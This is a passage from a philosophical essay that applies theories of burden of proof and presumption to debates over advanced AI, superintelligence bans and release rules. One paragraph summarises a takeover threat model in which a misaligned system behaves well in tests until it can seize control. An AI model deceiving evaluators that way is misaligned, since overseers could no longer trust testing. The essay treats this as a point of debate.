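# Identifying the status quo and the proponent in disputes over advanced AI development

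## Presumption, burden of proof and the status quo

The burden of proof is the duty to give adequate reasons for a position or lose the point. Courts have long relied on the idea, and people in disputes about advanced AI often invoke it, nearly always to place the burden on the other side. Developers and their defenders want critics to show that a system or line of research is dangerous, while critics want developers to show that it is safe. Philosophers of argument have several theories about where the burden falls, and the answer usually depends on what counts as the status quo and who proposes to depart from it.

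When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the default rule can determine whether the model is released. Suppose that a regulator must decide by Friday whether a new model may go on sale. Most of the test results are reassuring, a few are worrying, and nobody is sure that the tests measure the right thing. The developer wants the critic to prove that the model is dangerous, while the critic wants the developer to prove that it is safe. If the rule allows sales unless someone shows that a model is dangerous, this one goes on sale, but if the rule requires someone to show that a model is safe first, it stays off the market on the same evidence.

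The scene is invented, but both complaints are real. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that when people test language models and find no evidence of danger, "by default the model is assumed to be safe". *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, on the same forum, raises the opposite concern, that a temporary moratorium would continue indefinitely because nobody knows how to "prove" a new system safe. The inconclusive results are realistic too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra, who works on investigations of AI companies at the evaluator METR, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" (Cotra, 2026). She finds no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and she thinks the companies' own claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

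### What a burden of proof does

Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, treats burdens of proof as decision rules for cases of uncertainty. His example is a jury that must decide whether a defendant's negligence caused the plaintiff's injury. If the jury is certain either way, the burden does not affect its verdict. If the evidence gives the jury no reason to favour either side, the plaintiff loses, because she carries what lawyers call the risk of nonpersuasion. Between those extremes the jury needs a *standard of proof*, which sets how strong the reasons must be to meet the burden. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, lists the three that the law recognises: preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

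The burden and standard of proof together determine who wins. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the regulator's model is dangerous, and let *t* be the standard, the probability that a party's claim must exceed. A critic who bears the burden wins when *p* > *t*. A developer who bears it wins when 1 − *p* > *t*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *t*. When *p* is between 1 − *t* and *t*, inclusive, neither can meet the standard, so whoever bears the burden loses.

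If the regulator puts *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, at 30% and the standard of proof *t* is 50%, the critic cannot prove danger but the developer can prove safety, so the model goes on sale whoever bears the burden. If *t* is 95%, roughly "beyond reasonable doubt", neither can prove their case. The model then goes on sale if the critic had to prove danger, and stays off the market if the developer had to prove safety. The burden decides every case where *p* is between 5% and 95% at the higher standard, but only an exact tie at the lower one.

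The standard of proof matters as much as who must meet it, and in practice each side tends to set a high standard for the other. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". On the other side, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone. The reviewer replies that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

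The arithmetic works only if the regulator can put a number on *p*. Solum calls that condition *risk* and contrasts it with *ignorance*, in which there is no basis for any number. Under ignorance, a decision-maker might treat all the possibilities as equally likely, pick the action with the best worst case, or pick the one with the best best case. Solum finds no decisive argument for any of these as a general rule. Treating the possibilities as equally likely is especially awkward because the result depends on how one lists them. The chance of danger is one half if the list is "safe" and "dangerous", but splitting "dangerous" into "dangerous at once" and "dangerous later" raises it to two thirds, though nobody has learned anything. No standard of proof can help a regulator in ignorance, so the outcome depends only on who bears the burden.

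### Presumption, status quo and proponent

A claim or arrangement has a *presumption* in its favour when people keep it until someone gives sufficient reason against it. The burden of proof therefore falls on its opponents. The classic account is in *Elements of Rhetoric* by Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop and logician. Whately describes a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", not a "preponderance of probability" in favour of a claim. A court presumes a prisoner innocent without holding that most prisoners are innocent, or that this one probably is. If it took his innocence for granted, it would have to release him at once. The presumption means only that his accusers must prove their case.

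Later writers have allowed for presumptions that do rest on evidence. Bodlović (2020), in *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, separates *cognitive* presumptions, which serve the search for truth, from *practical* ones, which serve decisions under uncertainty. "The Earth is round" is cognitive, because the evidence for it is so strong and well known that anyone who denies it should make their case first. The presumption that the accused is innocent is practical, because it exists to avoid the worse of two errors. Walton's example of a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded is also practical. He does well to presume that it is loaded, although he has no evidence that it is. Arguments about AI use both kinds. "New technologies generally turn out well" is a cognitive presumption in favour of developers, and "treat a powerful system as dangerous, because we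 may not get a second try" is a practical one against them. The two can conflict even when neither speaker is wrong about the facts.

The *status quo* is the state of affairs, or set of beliefs, that a change is said to depart from, and the *proponent* is the party whose claim or proposal needs defence. A *baseline* is a candidate for the status quo, used to determine who is proposing a change. The AI debate has at least three: continued development, a world without advanced AI, and the absence of catastrophe. Walton observes that doing nothing can itself be a significant course of action, since it may preserve the status quo or disrupt it. For example, a government that does not intervene while companies train larger models keeps the law unchanged but allows the world to change.

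In a *mixed dispute*, the parties hold opposed *standpoints*, which are positions for or against the same proposition. If one party merely doubts what the other asserts, the dispute is not mixed, and the doubter has nothing to defend. A reader who says "Yudkowsky and Soares have not convinced me" only doubts, whereas the headline of the Reason review takes a standpoint by denying that superintelligent AI will kill its readers. *A Pracmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) holds that each party to a mixed dispute must defend its own standpoint, and that the remaining problem is who goes first. The maxim that whoever asserts must prove does little to settle this, because both parties have asserted something.

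Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish an *attitudinal* burden, the requirement to have sufficient evidence for a proposition, from a *dialectical* burden, the requirement to give arguments for it as part of a deliberation. A developer might have no duty to argue publicly that a model is safe and still need good evidence before believing it. Winning a dispute over who must argue first would not remove that need.

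### Disputes about facts and disputes about policy

"Advanced AI threatens human survival" is a proposition, so it is either true or false. "Prohibit superintelligence" is a proposal, which can't be true or false in the same way. Campaigners naturally present the two together. The home page of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says that top experts rate the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war, and directly below, that a prohibition can prevent this. But someone could accept the warning and still reject a ban as unenforceable, or find the warning unproved and still support a ban as a precaution.

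The same person can therefore be the proponent in one dispute and the respondent in the other. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported in September that technology leaders had warned that their own advanced systems could endanger humanity. If one of those leaders opposes a prohibition, he is a proponent on the factual question, where he must give reasons for his warning, and a respondent on the policy question, where someone else has made the proposal. The roles are reversed for a lobbyist who doubts that AI is dangerous and wants to repeal an existing safety law. He is a respondent on the facts and a proponent on the policy. A claim about who bears the burden of proof is therefore unclear unless it specifies the dispute.

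The two kinds of dispute also end differently. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) point out in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* that the law has to reach practical decisions, whereas a critical discussion often aims only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and then it may not matter whether the belief passes any threshold. Two researchers arguing about extinction can both learn something even if they finish at 10% and 40%, but a legislature has to either pass a bill or not. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence, illustrated the burden in everyday persuasion with an example that *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) examines. One person is trying to get another to act, and the burden is the risk that the other, being in doubt, will do nothing. A campaigner before a legislature runs that risk whether or not the burden ought to fall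 on them.

Meeting the burden of proof on the factual question also doesn't automatically meet it on the policy question. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that in advising governments he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%, though he privately thinks the risk is higher. A 10% chance is far from proof that AI *will* wipe out humanity, but it does seem enough to show that AI *threatens* to, and a legislator might think it ample reason for drastic measures. She would still want to know whether a prohibition would work and what it would cost, and the 10% figure has no bearing on either.

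### Two senses of "default"

The word "default" causes its own confusion because it can mean either a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes or a rule about what to accept until someone argues otherwise. Bensinger and colleagues make a forecast when they write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a rule for a different dispute about AI, that people should treat AI systems as non-conscious "unless proven otherwise". Part of its argument is that attributing consciousness too early would harm human interests, which is a reason to adopt a rule but not a reason to believe a forecast.

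The forecast that "the default outcome is catastrophe" does not by itself place a burden of proof on anyone else. It is a contested factual claim, so whoever makes it can expect to be asked for reasons. Giving good reasons meets that burden without shifting it to the other side. To conclude from the forecast that developers must prove their systems safe, one needs a further premise, perhaps that the presumption always favors the expected course of events, or that irreversible harms justify a practical presumption against whoever might cause them. Whately's definition rules out the first premise, because he does not treat presumption as a matter of probability.

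Sometimes one sentence uses both senses. When *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says that a moratorium would continue "by default", it predicts what officials would do, and it bases that prediction on a rule they would be following, under which unproved safety counts against release. A reader could agree with the prediction and also think the rule is a good one.

### Four theories and a test

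Public argument has no judge to say where the burden of proof lies, as a courtroom does, and the Victorian logician Alfred Sidgwick thought this was fatal to the whole apparatus of presumption and burden of proof. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, report his objection that outside institutions with authority to make rules, nobody is bound by what another person considers a fair presumption, and the only penalty for misplacing the burden is that an assertion stays untested and the audience unconvinced. The objection has less force in arguments over policy than in arguments over facts, because a legislature's inaction is a real penalty. In either case, without a judge, the parties need a reason to accept a theory's allocation of the burden that does not depend on which side they are on.

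Four theories offer ways to assign the presumption or the burden of proof. Whately gives the presumption to whatever is already in place, including existing institutions, and asks anyone who wants a change to justify it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, as summarised by Godden and Walton, gives it to the usual course of things and to the most plausible of the rival claims. Pragma-dialectics, the school of van Eemeren and Houtlosser, treats argument as a procedure for resolving differences of opinion, in which the premises the parties already share determine who must defend a standpoint first. Douglas Walton makes the burden depend on the type of dialogue. In Walton (2010), the parties set the burden for the whole dispute at its opening stage, and smaller burdens attach to particular arguments along the way.

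Each theory should be judged by whether it assigns the burden of proof to the same party when the facts are the same. Suppose two people agree about what the models can do, what the law permits and how strong the evidence of danger is, but one describes the status quo as continued development and the other as a world without advanced AI. If a theory gives them a reason to prefer one description, it identifies which of them has the burden, and that person can at least be asked to make their case first. If the theory is compatible with both descriptions, each person will apply it correctly and conclude that the other has the burden.

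## Three candidates for the status quo in AI development

Whether a company changes the status quo by training a model larger than any before it depends on what we take the status quo to be. If the status quo is continued AI development, the company is carrying on as usual, because AI companies train larger models every year, and anyone who wants to stop the company is proposing a change. If the status quo is a world without advanced AI, the company is proposing the change, because no such model has existed before. If the status quo is the absence of catastrophe, the answer depends on how dangerous the model is.

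### Continued development

AI laboratories already exist, have investors and regularly release new models, while a law to stop them would be new. Critics of such laws usually start from this fact. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do* (2026), Del Schlangen criticizes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Schlangen objects that it appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, which implies that development should continue until someone can point to harm. In the UK, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposal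 for a superintelligence ban, but the government does not think a ban is the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a fuller defence of this baseline in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which the Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argues that nearly all living Americans have taken for granted that their country would dominate much of the world and keep them fairly safe, and that no truly radical technological change would take place. He thinks AI is about to end the second condition and that the first is under strain too. He concludes that there is no "ongoing stasis" option, so the remaining question is whether people will at least "get something for our trouble". He expects immense benefits from AI, including a longer period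 of American leadership, sees no prospect of an international agreement to stop it, and writes that "we already have taken the plunge".

In Cowen's essay, the settled state is a stasis without radical technological change, which AI ends, rather than continued AI development. He denies that anyone can offer to keep this stasis, so a campaigner for a halt is also choosing an upheaval and has to show that it would be a better one. This argument depends on his forecast. If governments could agree to stop, the stasis might last a while longer, and the campaigner would be defending it. In a comment on Cowen's post, the economics writer Noah Smith praised it but objected that people had been living with truly radical technological change for over a decade. If he is right, people are used to rapid change, which supports treating continued development as the baseline better than Cowen's own history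 does.

Cowen also responds to warnings of extinction by recommending "radical agnosticism" about AI. He argues that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, and that every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is therefore unlikely. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this amounts to saying that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, a situation that would be extremely uncertain without anyone finding the uncertainty reassuring.

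Alexander looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. Perhaps Cowen is relying on a base rate, since a hundred or so major inventions have not killed humanity. But one could equally count the dozen or so times that a species in the human line gave rise to a more intelligent successor, each of which, on Alexander's telling, wiped out its predecessor. The base rate is then close to 100%, and someone has to argue for one count over the other. Or perhaps extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning people could make the starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium for their reactor or converts to their religion. This is the difficulty about listing possibilities that Solum's account of ignorance ran into. (Alexander comes close to it himself when he recommends 50% for any statement about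 which one knows nothing.)

Finally, Alexander suggests that Cowen is applying a burden of proof, under which a scenario has zero probability unless someone can prove that it will happen. He compares this to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did. They didn't ask for evidence that it did not spread, because that was their null hypothesis. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called a similar exchange "null hypothesis football", in which one person assumes the risk is zero until convinced otherwise and the other assumes AI is risky until convinced it is safe. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and asks Cowen for a number.

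I think these objections succeed against the step from uncertainty to safety.

They do not affect Cowen's claim that the stasis is over, which could be true even if the risk were 33%. The two men also disagree about what carrying on as usual would mean. Cowen thinks Americans designed, or at least tolerated, a decentralised society so that it could take plunges of this kind. Alexander replies, only half joking, that they designed it for "excellence at strangling innovation". By his description, it would be normal for American institutions to obstruct AI.

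Continued development is a difficult baseline mainly because it is a trend, and people can disagree about what counts as continuing a trend. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If a law held Anthropic to the earlier pace, opponents would call it a brake on development, but supporters could say that development would continue exactly as it did in 2025 and that the acceleration is the change.

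Each model is also new in itself, and companies and governments sometimes treat it that way. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, gives an example in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its capacity for cyberattacks. The US government then set up voluntary reviews of models before deployment, and later used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to disable both Mythos and a scaled-back version. Anyone defending the status quo in AI now has to decide whether it includes interventions like these.

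### A world without advanced AI

One candidate for the status quo is the present world, in which superintelligence does not exist. Several companies are trying to build it, so on this baseline they are proposing a change and bear the burden of justifying it. Bensinger and colleagues want nobody to build superintelligence at least until "a scientific consensus exists" that humanity would survive. Their position combines a presumption against building it with a high standard of proof for overcoming that presumption.

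Their case for it rests on the claim that developers would have to get superintelligence right on the first critical try. Companies grow their systems through training and cannot reliably choose or inspect the goals that result. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it could take over, so good behaviour in tests would not show that it was safe. People usually come to trust a new technology by using it, seeing it fail and repairing it, but on this account nobody would be left to learn from a takeover. Waiting for clearer evidence would not help, because nobody can predict where the point of no return lies.

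A technology's absence does not count for much by itself, since even a better kettle is a departure from the world without it. For Miotti, the absence of superintelligence matters because the world's security arrangements assume that humans control the most dangerous weapons, and superintelligence would "upend" that assumption. He wants to preserve human control, which already exists, and not merely the absence of a machine. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

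He also disputes Cowen's view that an agreement is out of reach. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands builds the machines that make them, and the data centres are visible by satellite. Governments could therefore monitor a prohibition much as they monitor nuclear weapons. Miotti admits that the US government has little interest in cooperating, and that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring would fail. But if a treaty is possible at all, Cowen's stasis is partly a choice.

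Keeping superintelligence out of the world would require a great deal of change. Bensinger and colleagues forecast extinction if governments do not halt development. To prevent it, they want an effective worldwide ban, tight control over AI chips, and an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down the most advanced AI projects. Their position is consistent, because a forecast and a presumption can start from different baselines. But a critic can fairly ask them to justify the changes to law and industry that they would make to preserve a world without superintelligence.

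Some people doubt that the absence of superintelligence needs any protection. *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that it is reasonable to start by assuming it will not arrive soon, because the chance of it arriving in any given decade is small. If the critic is right, the world will remain without superintelligence for now whether or not anyone bans it.

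The harder problem is deciding whether the world without advanced AI has ended, and if so, when. Millions of people already use systems that would have seemed very advanced a few years ago, and most campaigners do not propose to take them away. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence but only manage the powerful general systems "which we already have". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly propose to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. This is sensible, but what counts as "current" depends on when the agreement is made. A freeze on capabilities in 2024 would have prevented systems that an agreement in 2026 would protect.

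Other proposals set the limit elsewhere. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty that forbids superintelligence and also any activity that materially advances toward it, on the ground that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The Sanders and Casar bill may even outlaw systems that companies have already built. One of its precursor traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill's supporters could still say that they are preventing superintelligence, but if the bill also bans existing systems, they are the ones proposing a change in that part of it.

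The baseline also weakens over time. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to become more entangled with the world economy, which would make it harder and costlier to shut down. The longer a campaign for a shutdown takes to succeed, the more existing arrangements it would have to disrupt.

### The absence of catastrophe

One candidate for the status quo is humanity's continued survival, and it seems reasonable to ask anyone who endangers it to justify doing so. This baseline is an outcome rather than a level of technology, so a small model that helped someone start a pandemic would depart from it, while a superintelligence that was certain to be harmless would not.

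The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described the resulting burden of proof early on, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He wrote that developers must show that their AI will be safe, "just like with any other product or service", both at deployment and throughout its working life, and that safety researchers do not have to show that it may be dangerous. He quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, as objecting to the opposite rule because the world cannot safely wait for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic. By the time the uncertainty is gone, it could be too late.

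Baum's point is a good reason not to demand conclusive proof from critics, but it doesn't settle how much evidence they should have to offer. The comparison with other products is less convincing. Yampolskiy himself complains that software companies make users click "Agree" on terms that disclaim responsibility and waive any guarantee that the product works. If AI is like other software, its makers do not in practice bear the burden he describes. He needs an argument that they should, and the danger of the technology is a better basis for one than manufacturers' usual practice.

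His standard of proof is also a problem, because developers would have to show that the system is safe regardless of what it learns or where people use it. He compares this with showing that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, and concedes that the best developers can hope for is to show some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. In a later interview, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs step by step, he likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more while the system modified itself.

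No developer can meet a 100% standard of proof, however small the danger, so a rule that requires it is a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

More recent versions are less demanding, and a developer could at least try to meet the burden they set. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the evolutionary value of general intelligence is an open question and might even be negative, so nobody should take the benefits of building it artificially for granted. It treats precaution as a way to allocate the burden of proof, "not an absolute prohibition", and would have proponents show that the risks are manageable. An essay from The Ethics Centre argues more narrowly that the burden should not fall on people who raise concerns while there is no agreed scientific method for verifying that AI systems are aligned with human aims. *Shifting the burden of proof* would have a government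 body, or one the government approves, review developers' evidence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the present is not a "risk-free baseline" either. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He responds to the slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies by saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

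His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

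(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Life expectancy is then 1/*m*₀ without a launch and 1/*m*₁ after a successful one, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk by the same calculation would be one in three. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research can also reduce the risk over time, which often makes some delay worthwhile, typically a few years at most. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Under many assumptions, he prefers reaching the capability quickly and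 pausing briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom and Yampolskiy count different things. Yampolskiy wants to protect the survival of humanity, which continues despite 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts the lives of people who exist now and sets future generations aside. When he posted the paper on a forum, he stressed that an all-things-considered judgement about the best timeline would need to include other important factors. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects the paper's accelerationism as abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about an AI apocalypse before he reaches 65, so he objects as one of the people whose lives the model counts.

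Even so, humanity's survival is not secure without AI. Browne (2026), who supports a prohibition on superintelligence, writes that humanity has been fortunate not to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. If all such dangers together carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance over a century would be about 9.5%, close to the 10% that Hinton said he would give governments for AI over 20 years. A superintelligence that removed those dangers would offset some of its own risk, and a ban would forgo that reduction.

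Developers still bear the burden of proof under Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A surgeon has to explain why the patient should accept the operation. The patient's illness makes that easier, because going without the operation is also bad, but the surgeon cannot operate just because no one has proved that the operation will fail.

The objection does show that people cannot use this baseline to identify the proponent until they know which course is more dangerous. Yampolskiy would name the developers and Bostrom could name the supporters of a permanent ban, each arguing that the other side's course endangers lives. They would have to settle much of the dispute about risk before they could decide who had to prove what.

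### Four acts against the three baselines

The table shows who proposes a change when someone trains a larger model, bans superintelligence, releases a model's weights or repeals a testing requirement. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run it.

| Act | Continued development | World without advanced AI | Absence of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
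| Training a larger model | Whoever would stop the training | The developer | The developer, if the model adds to the danger |
| Banning superintelligence | Supporters of the ban | Those who want to build it | The builders, unless going without it is more dangerous |
| Releasing model weights | Whoever would stop the release, if releasing weights is normal practice; otherwise the developer | The developer, if the model falls after the cut-off date | The developer, if wider access adds to the danger |
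| Repealing a testing rule | Supporters of repeal, unless the baseline is development without the rule | Supporters of repeal, if it helps companies build new systems | Supporters of repeal, if the tests reduce the danger |

Whether a ban counts as a change to the status quo depends on which of the first two baselines is used. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham can correctly say that a ban would keep the world as it is, without superintelligence, and the government can correctly say that it would interrupt an existing industry. Whether training a larger model counts as a change also depends on the baseline, although a developer can sometimes argue that it is not a change under either one because the new model is only a modest improvement on systems already in use.

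Whether releasing a model's weights departs from the status quo depends on the company's past practice and on whether the model is already available. A company that has always published its weights continues its practice when it publishes the next set, while a company that has always kept them private makes a change. If the model is already available through the company's own service, the release adds no new capability, but it ends the company's control over who uses the model and how. The company also cannot recall the copies, which is a reason to ask for its evidence before the release if the status quo is taken to be the absence of catastrophe.

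The three baselines come closest to agreeing when someone proposes to repeal an existing rule. Suppose a law requiring companies to test their models has been in force for a year, and a lobbyist wants to abolish it. The law is part of how development now works, its removal would make new systems easier to build, and if the tests catch anything dangerous, removing them adds to the risk. The lobbyist therefore looks like the proponent on all three baselines. He can avoid that role only by denying that the tests do any good, or by arguing that the law was itself the departure and that he wants to restore what came before it. The second reply is more plausible after one year than after twenty, but none of the baselines specifies how long a rule must last before it becomes the status quo.

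## Whately's presumption for existing institutions and the proposed ban on superintelligence

Whately would put the burden of proof on the lobbyist who wants to repeal the testing law, but he would also show the lobbyist how to shift it to the law's defenders. *Elements of Rhetoric* gives a presumption to every existing institution, so whoever wants to abolish one must give a reason. A few pages later, Whately imagines someone who advises removing a restriction, and lets him reply that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so its defenders must prove that it is necessary. Both rules apply to a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would restrict an existing industry to prevent the creation of a new technology.

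### Whately's rule

Whately thinks most existing institutions could probably be improved, but he still favours them because "a change is not a good in itself". The person who demands a change should therefore speak first, and should prove "not merely an actual inconvenience, but the possibility of a change for the better". For example, someone who complains that a tax is a nuisance should also show that there could be a better way to raise the money.

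Whately also grants a presumption to prevailing opinion. He calls a claim that contradicts it a paradox, and puts the burden of proof on whoever maintains the claim, since people can't be expected to give up what they believe until they hear a reason. He allows that a paradox may be true, and thinks a true one is all the more important because few people have accepted it.

A presumption can also shift from one side to the other. Whately says that when Christianity was new, the burden of proof lay with its founder, and nobody had to accept his claims until he gave grounds for them. Once Christianity was established, the burden passed to those who denied its divine origin. Whately doesn't say when it passed, so his account doesn't help us decide how old the testing law must be before it counts as the status quo.

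According to Whately, the leaders of the Reformation had to justify every change they advocated, but not the practices they left alone, such as infant baptism. He complains that people often miss this distinction by treating the reformed Church of England as a single package. People can easily make the same mistake with a bill that has many provisions.

Some of Whately's advice is tactical, meant for people who want to win arguments fairly. He compares a party with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who might hold out against any attack but lose if they march into the open field. He also warns that an innocent man may raise suspicion against himself by trying to prove his innocence when he could challenge his accuser to prove the charge. Relying on the presumption in this way is poor advice for an AI company whose model might be dangerous. The company has most of the evidence about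 the model, so if it only challenges its critics to prove their case, legislators have to decide without that evidence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin (2026) gives its one-sentence text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

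The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for proper safeguards, since the people building the technology themselves see a "significant chance" that it will wipe out humanity. His description needs some defence, since the Statement uses the word "prohibition". The best defence is that the prohibition could be lifted if certain conditions were met. Similarly, nobody may sell a new drug before regulators approve it, and people don't usually call that a ban on the drug.

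Russell's description also changes which institution counts as the existing one. If the Statement proposes a ban, the existing institution is the AI industry, and the Statement's supporters are proposing an alteration. If it proposes safety measures, the existing institution is the general practice of making dangerous industries meet safety rules, and AI companies are asking for an exception. Greg Casar appeals to this general practice in defending the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, his bill with Sanders. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

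The comparison with other industries supports less than the Statement asks for. Most industries must follow safety rules, but few have had to wait for scientific consensus and then public approval. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* made this objection, asking whether any technology from fire to cellphones had ever met both criteria. Supporters could answer that the makers of earlier technologies never warned that their inventions could cause extinction. That is a good answer, but it relies on the danger of superintelligence rather than on the comparison.

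Campaigners can also claim the presumption in favor of a much larger institution, human society under human control, which superintelligence would change more than any law would. On that view, the companies bear the burden of proof because, like the early Christians, they are asking everyone to accept something new. The campaigners can wait for the companies to give their reasons.

Whately gives no test for deciding whether his rule protects an industry or the society that contains it. The Future of Life Institute concedes the point to its opponents in one place in its own press release, where it reports that only 5% of Americans in its poll support "the current status quo of unregulated development". That wording makes the industry's freedom the status quo and the industry's critics the people who want a change.

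The same poll helps the campaigners under Whately's other presumption, which favours prevailing opinion. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If that is the prevailing opinion, a developer who wants to go ahead now is maintaining a paradox and must defend it. Whately's two presumptions would then conflict, since the one for existing institutions favours the industry. But the poll is weak evidence of a settled belief, because it came from the organisation that launched the Statement and many respondents may not have thought about the subject before. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to include everyone outside the 5%, but a person can dislike unregulated development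 and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

Whately accepts that a presumption may favour different sides for different people. In a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, he gives each a presumption in favour of his own church, because neither should leave without a reason. This makes sense for a personal decision. An engineer at an AI company needs a reason to resign, and someone outside the industry needs a reason to welcome superintelligence. But the Anglican and the Presbyterian can keep attending different churches, while Congress has to make one law for everyone. If the engineer and the outsider each have a presumption on their own side, Congress still can't tell which of them has to persuade it.

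### The Act, one provision at a time

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is easier to assess if its supporters, like the leaders of the Reformation, have to justify each change they propose. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, the Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process, and would have the United States seek international agreements against superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

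The new agency is an alteration. Reason remarks sarcastically that saving humanity "naturally" requires another Cabinet department, and Whately would expect the sponsors to explain why an existing one could not do the work. The pause is also an alteration, because it would stop work that companies are doing now. The rules that would follow the pause are alterations too. Roll Call reports that they would require companies to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

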